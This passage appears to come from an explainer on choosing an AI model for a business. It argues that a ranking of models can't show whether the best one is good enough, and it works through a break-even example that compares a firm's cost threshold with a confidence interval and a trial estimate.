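For a ranking to be enough, failures must also do little harm and be easy to notice. When a wrong answer could harm a patient or lose a court case, even a small gap between models may be worth measuring.

A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough. Suppose the firm will buy a subscription only if the model completes enough tasks to cover its cost. If the firm breaks even at 30%, the whole interval of 46% to 73% is above that rate, so the firm can skip the trial and buy. If it breaks even at 57%, it would buy based on the initial estimate of 60% but not based on the estimate of 54% after the trial, so those 20 tasks change the decision.
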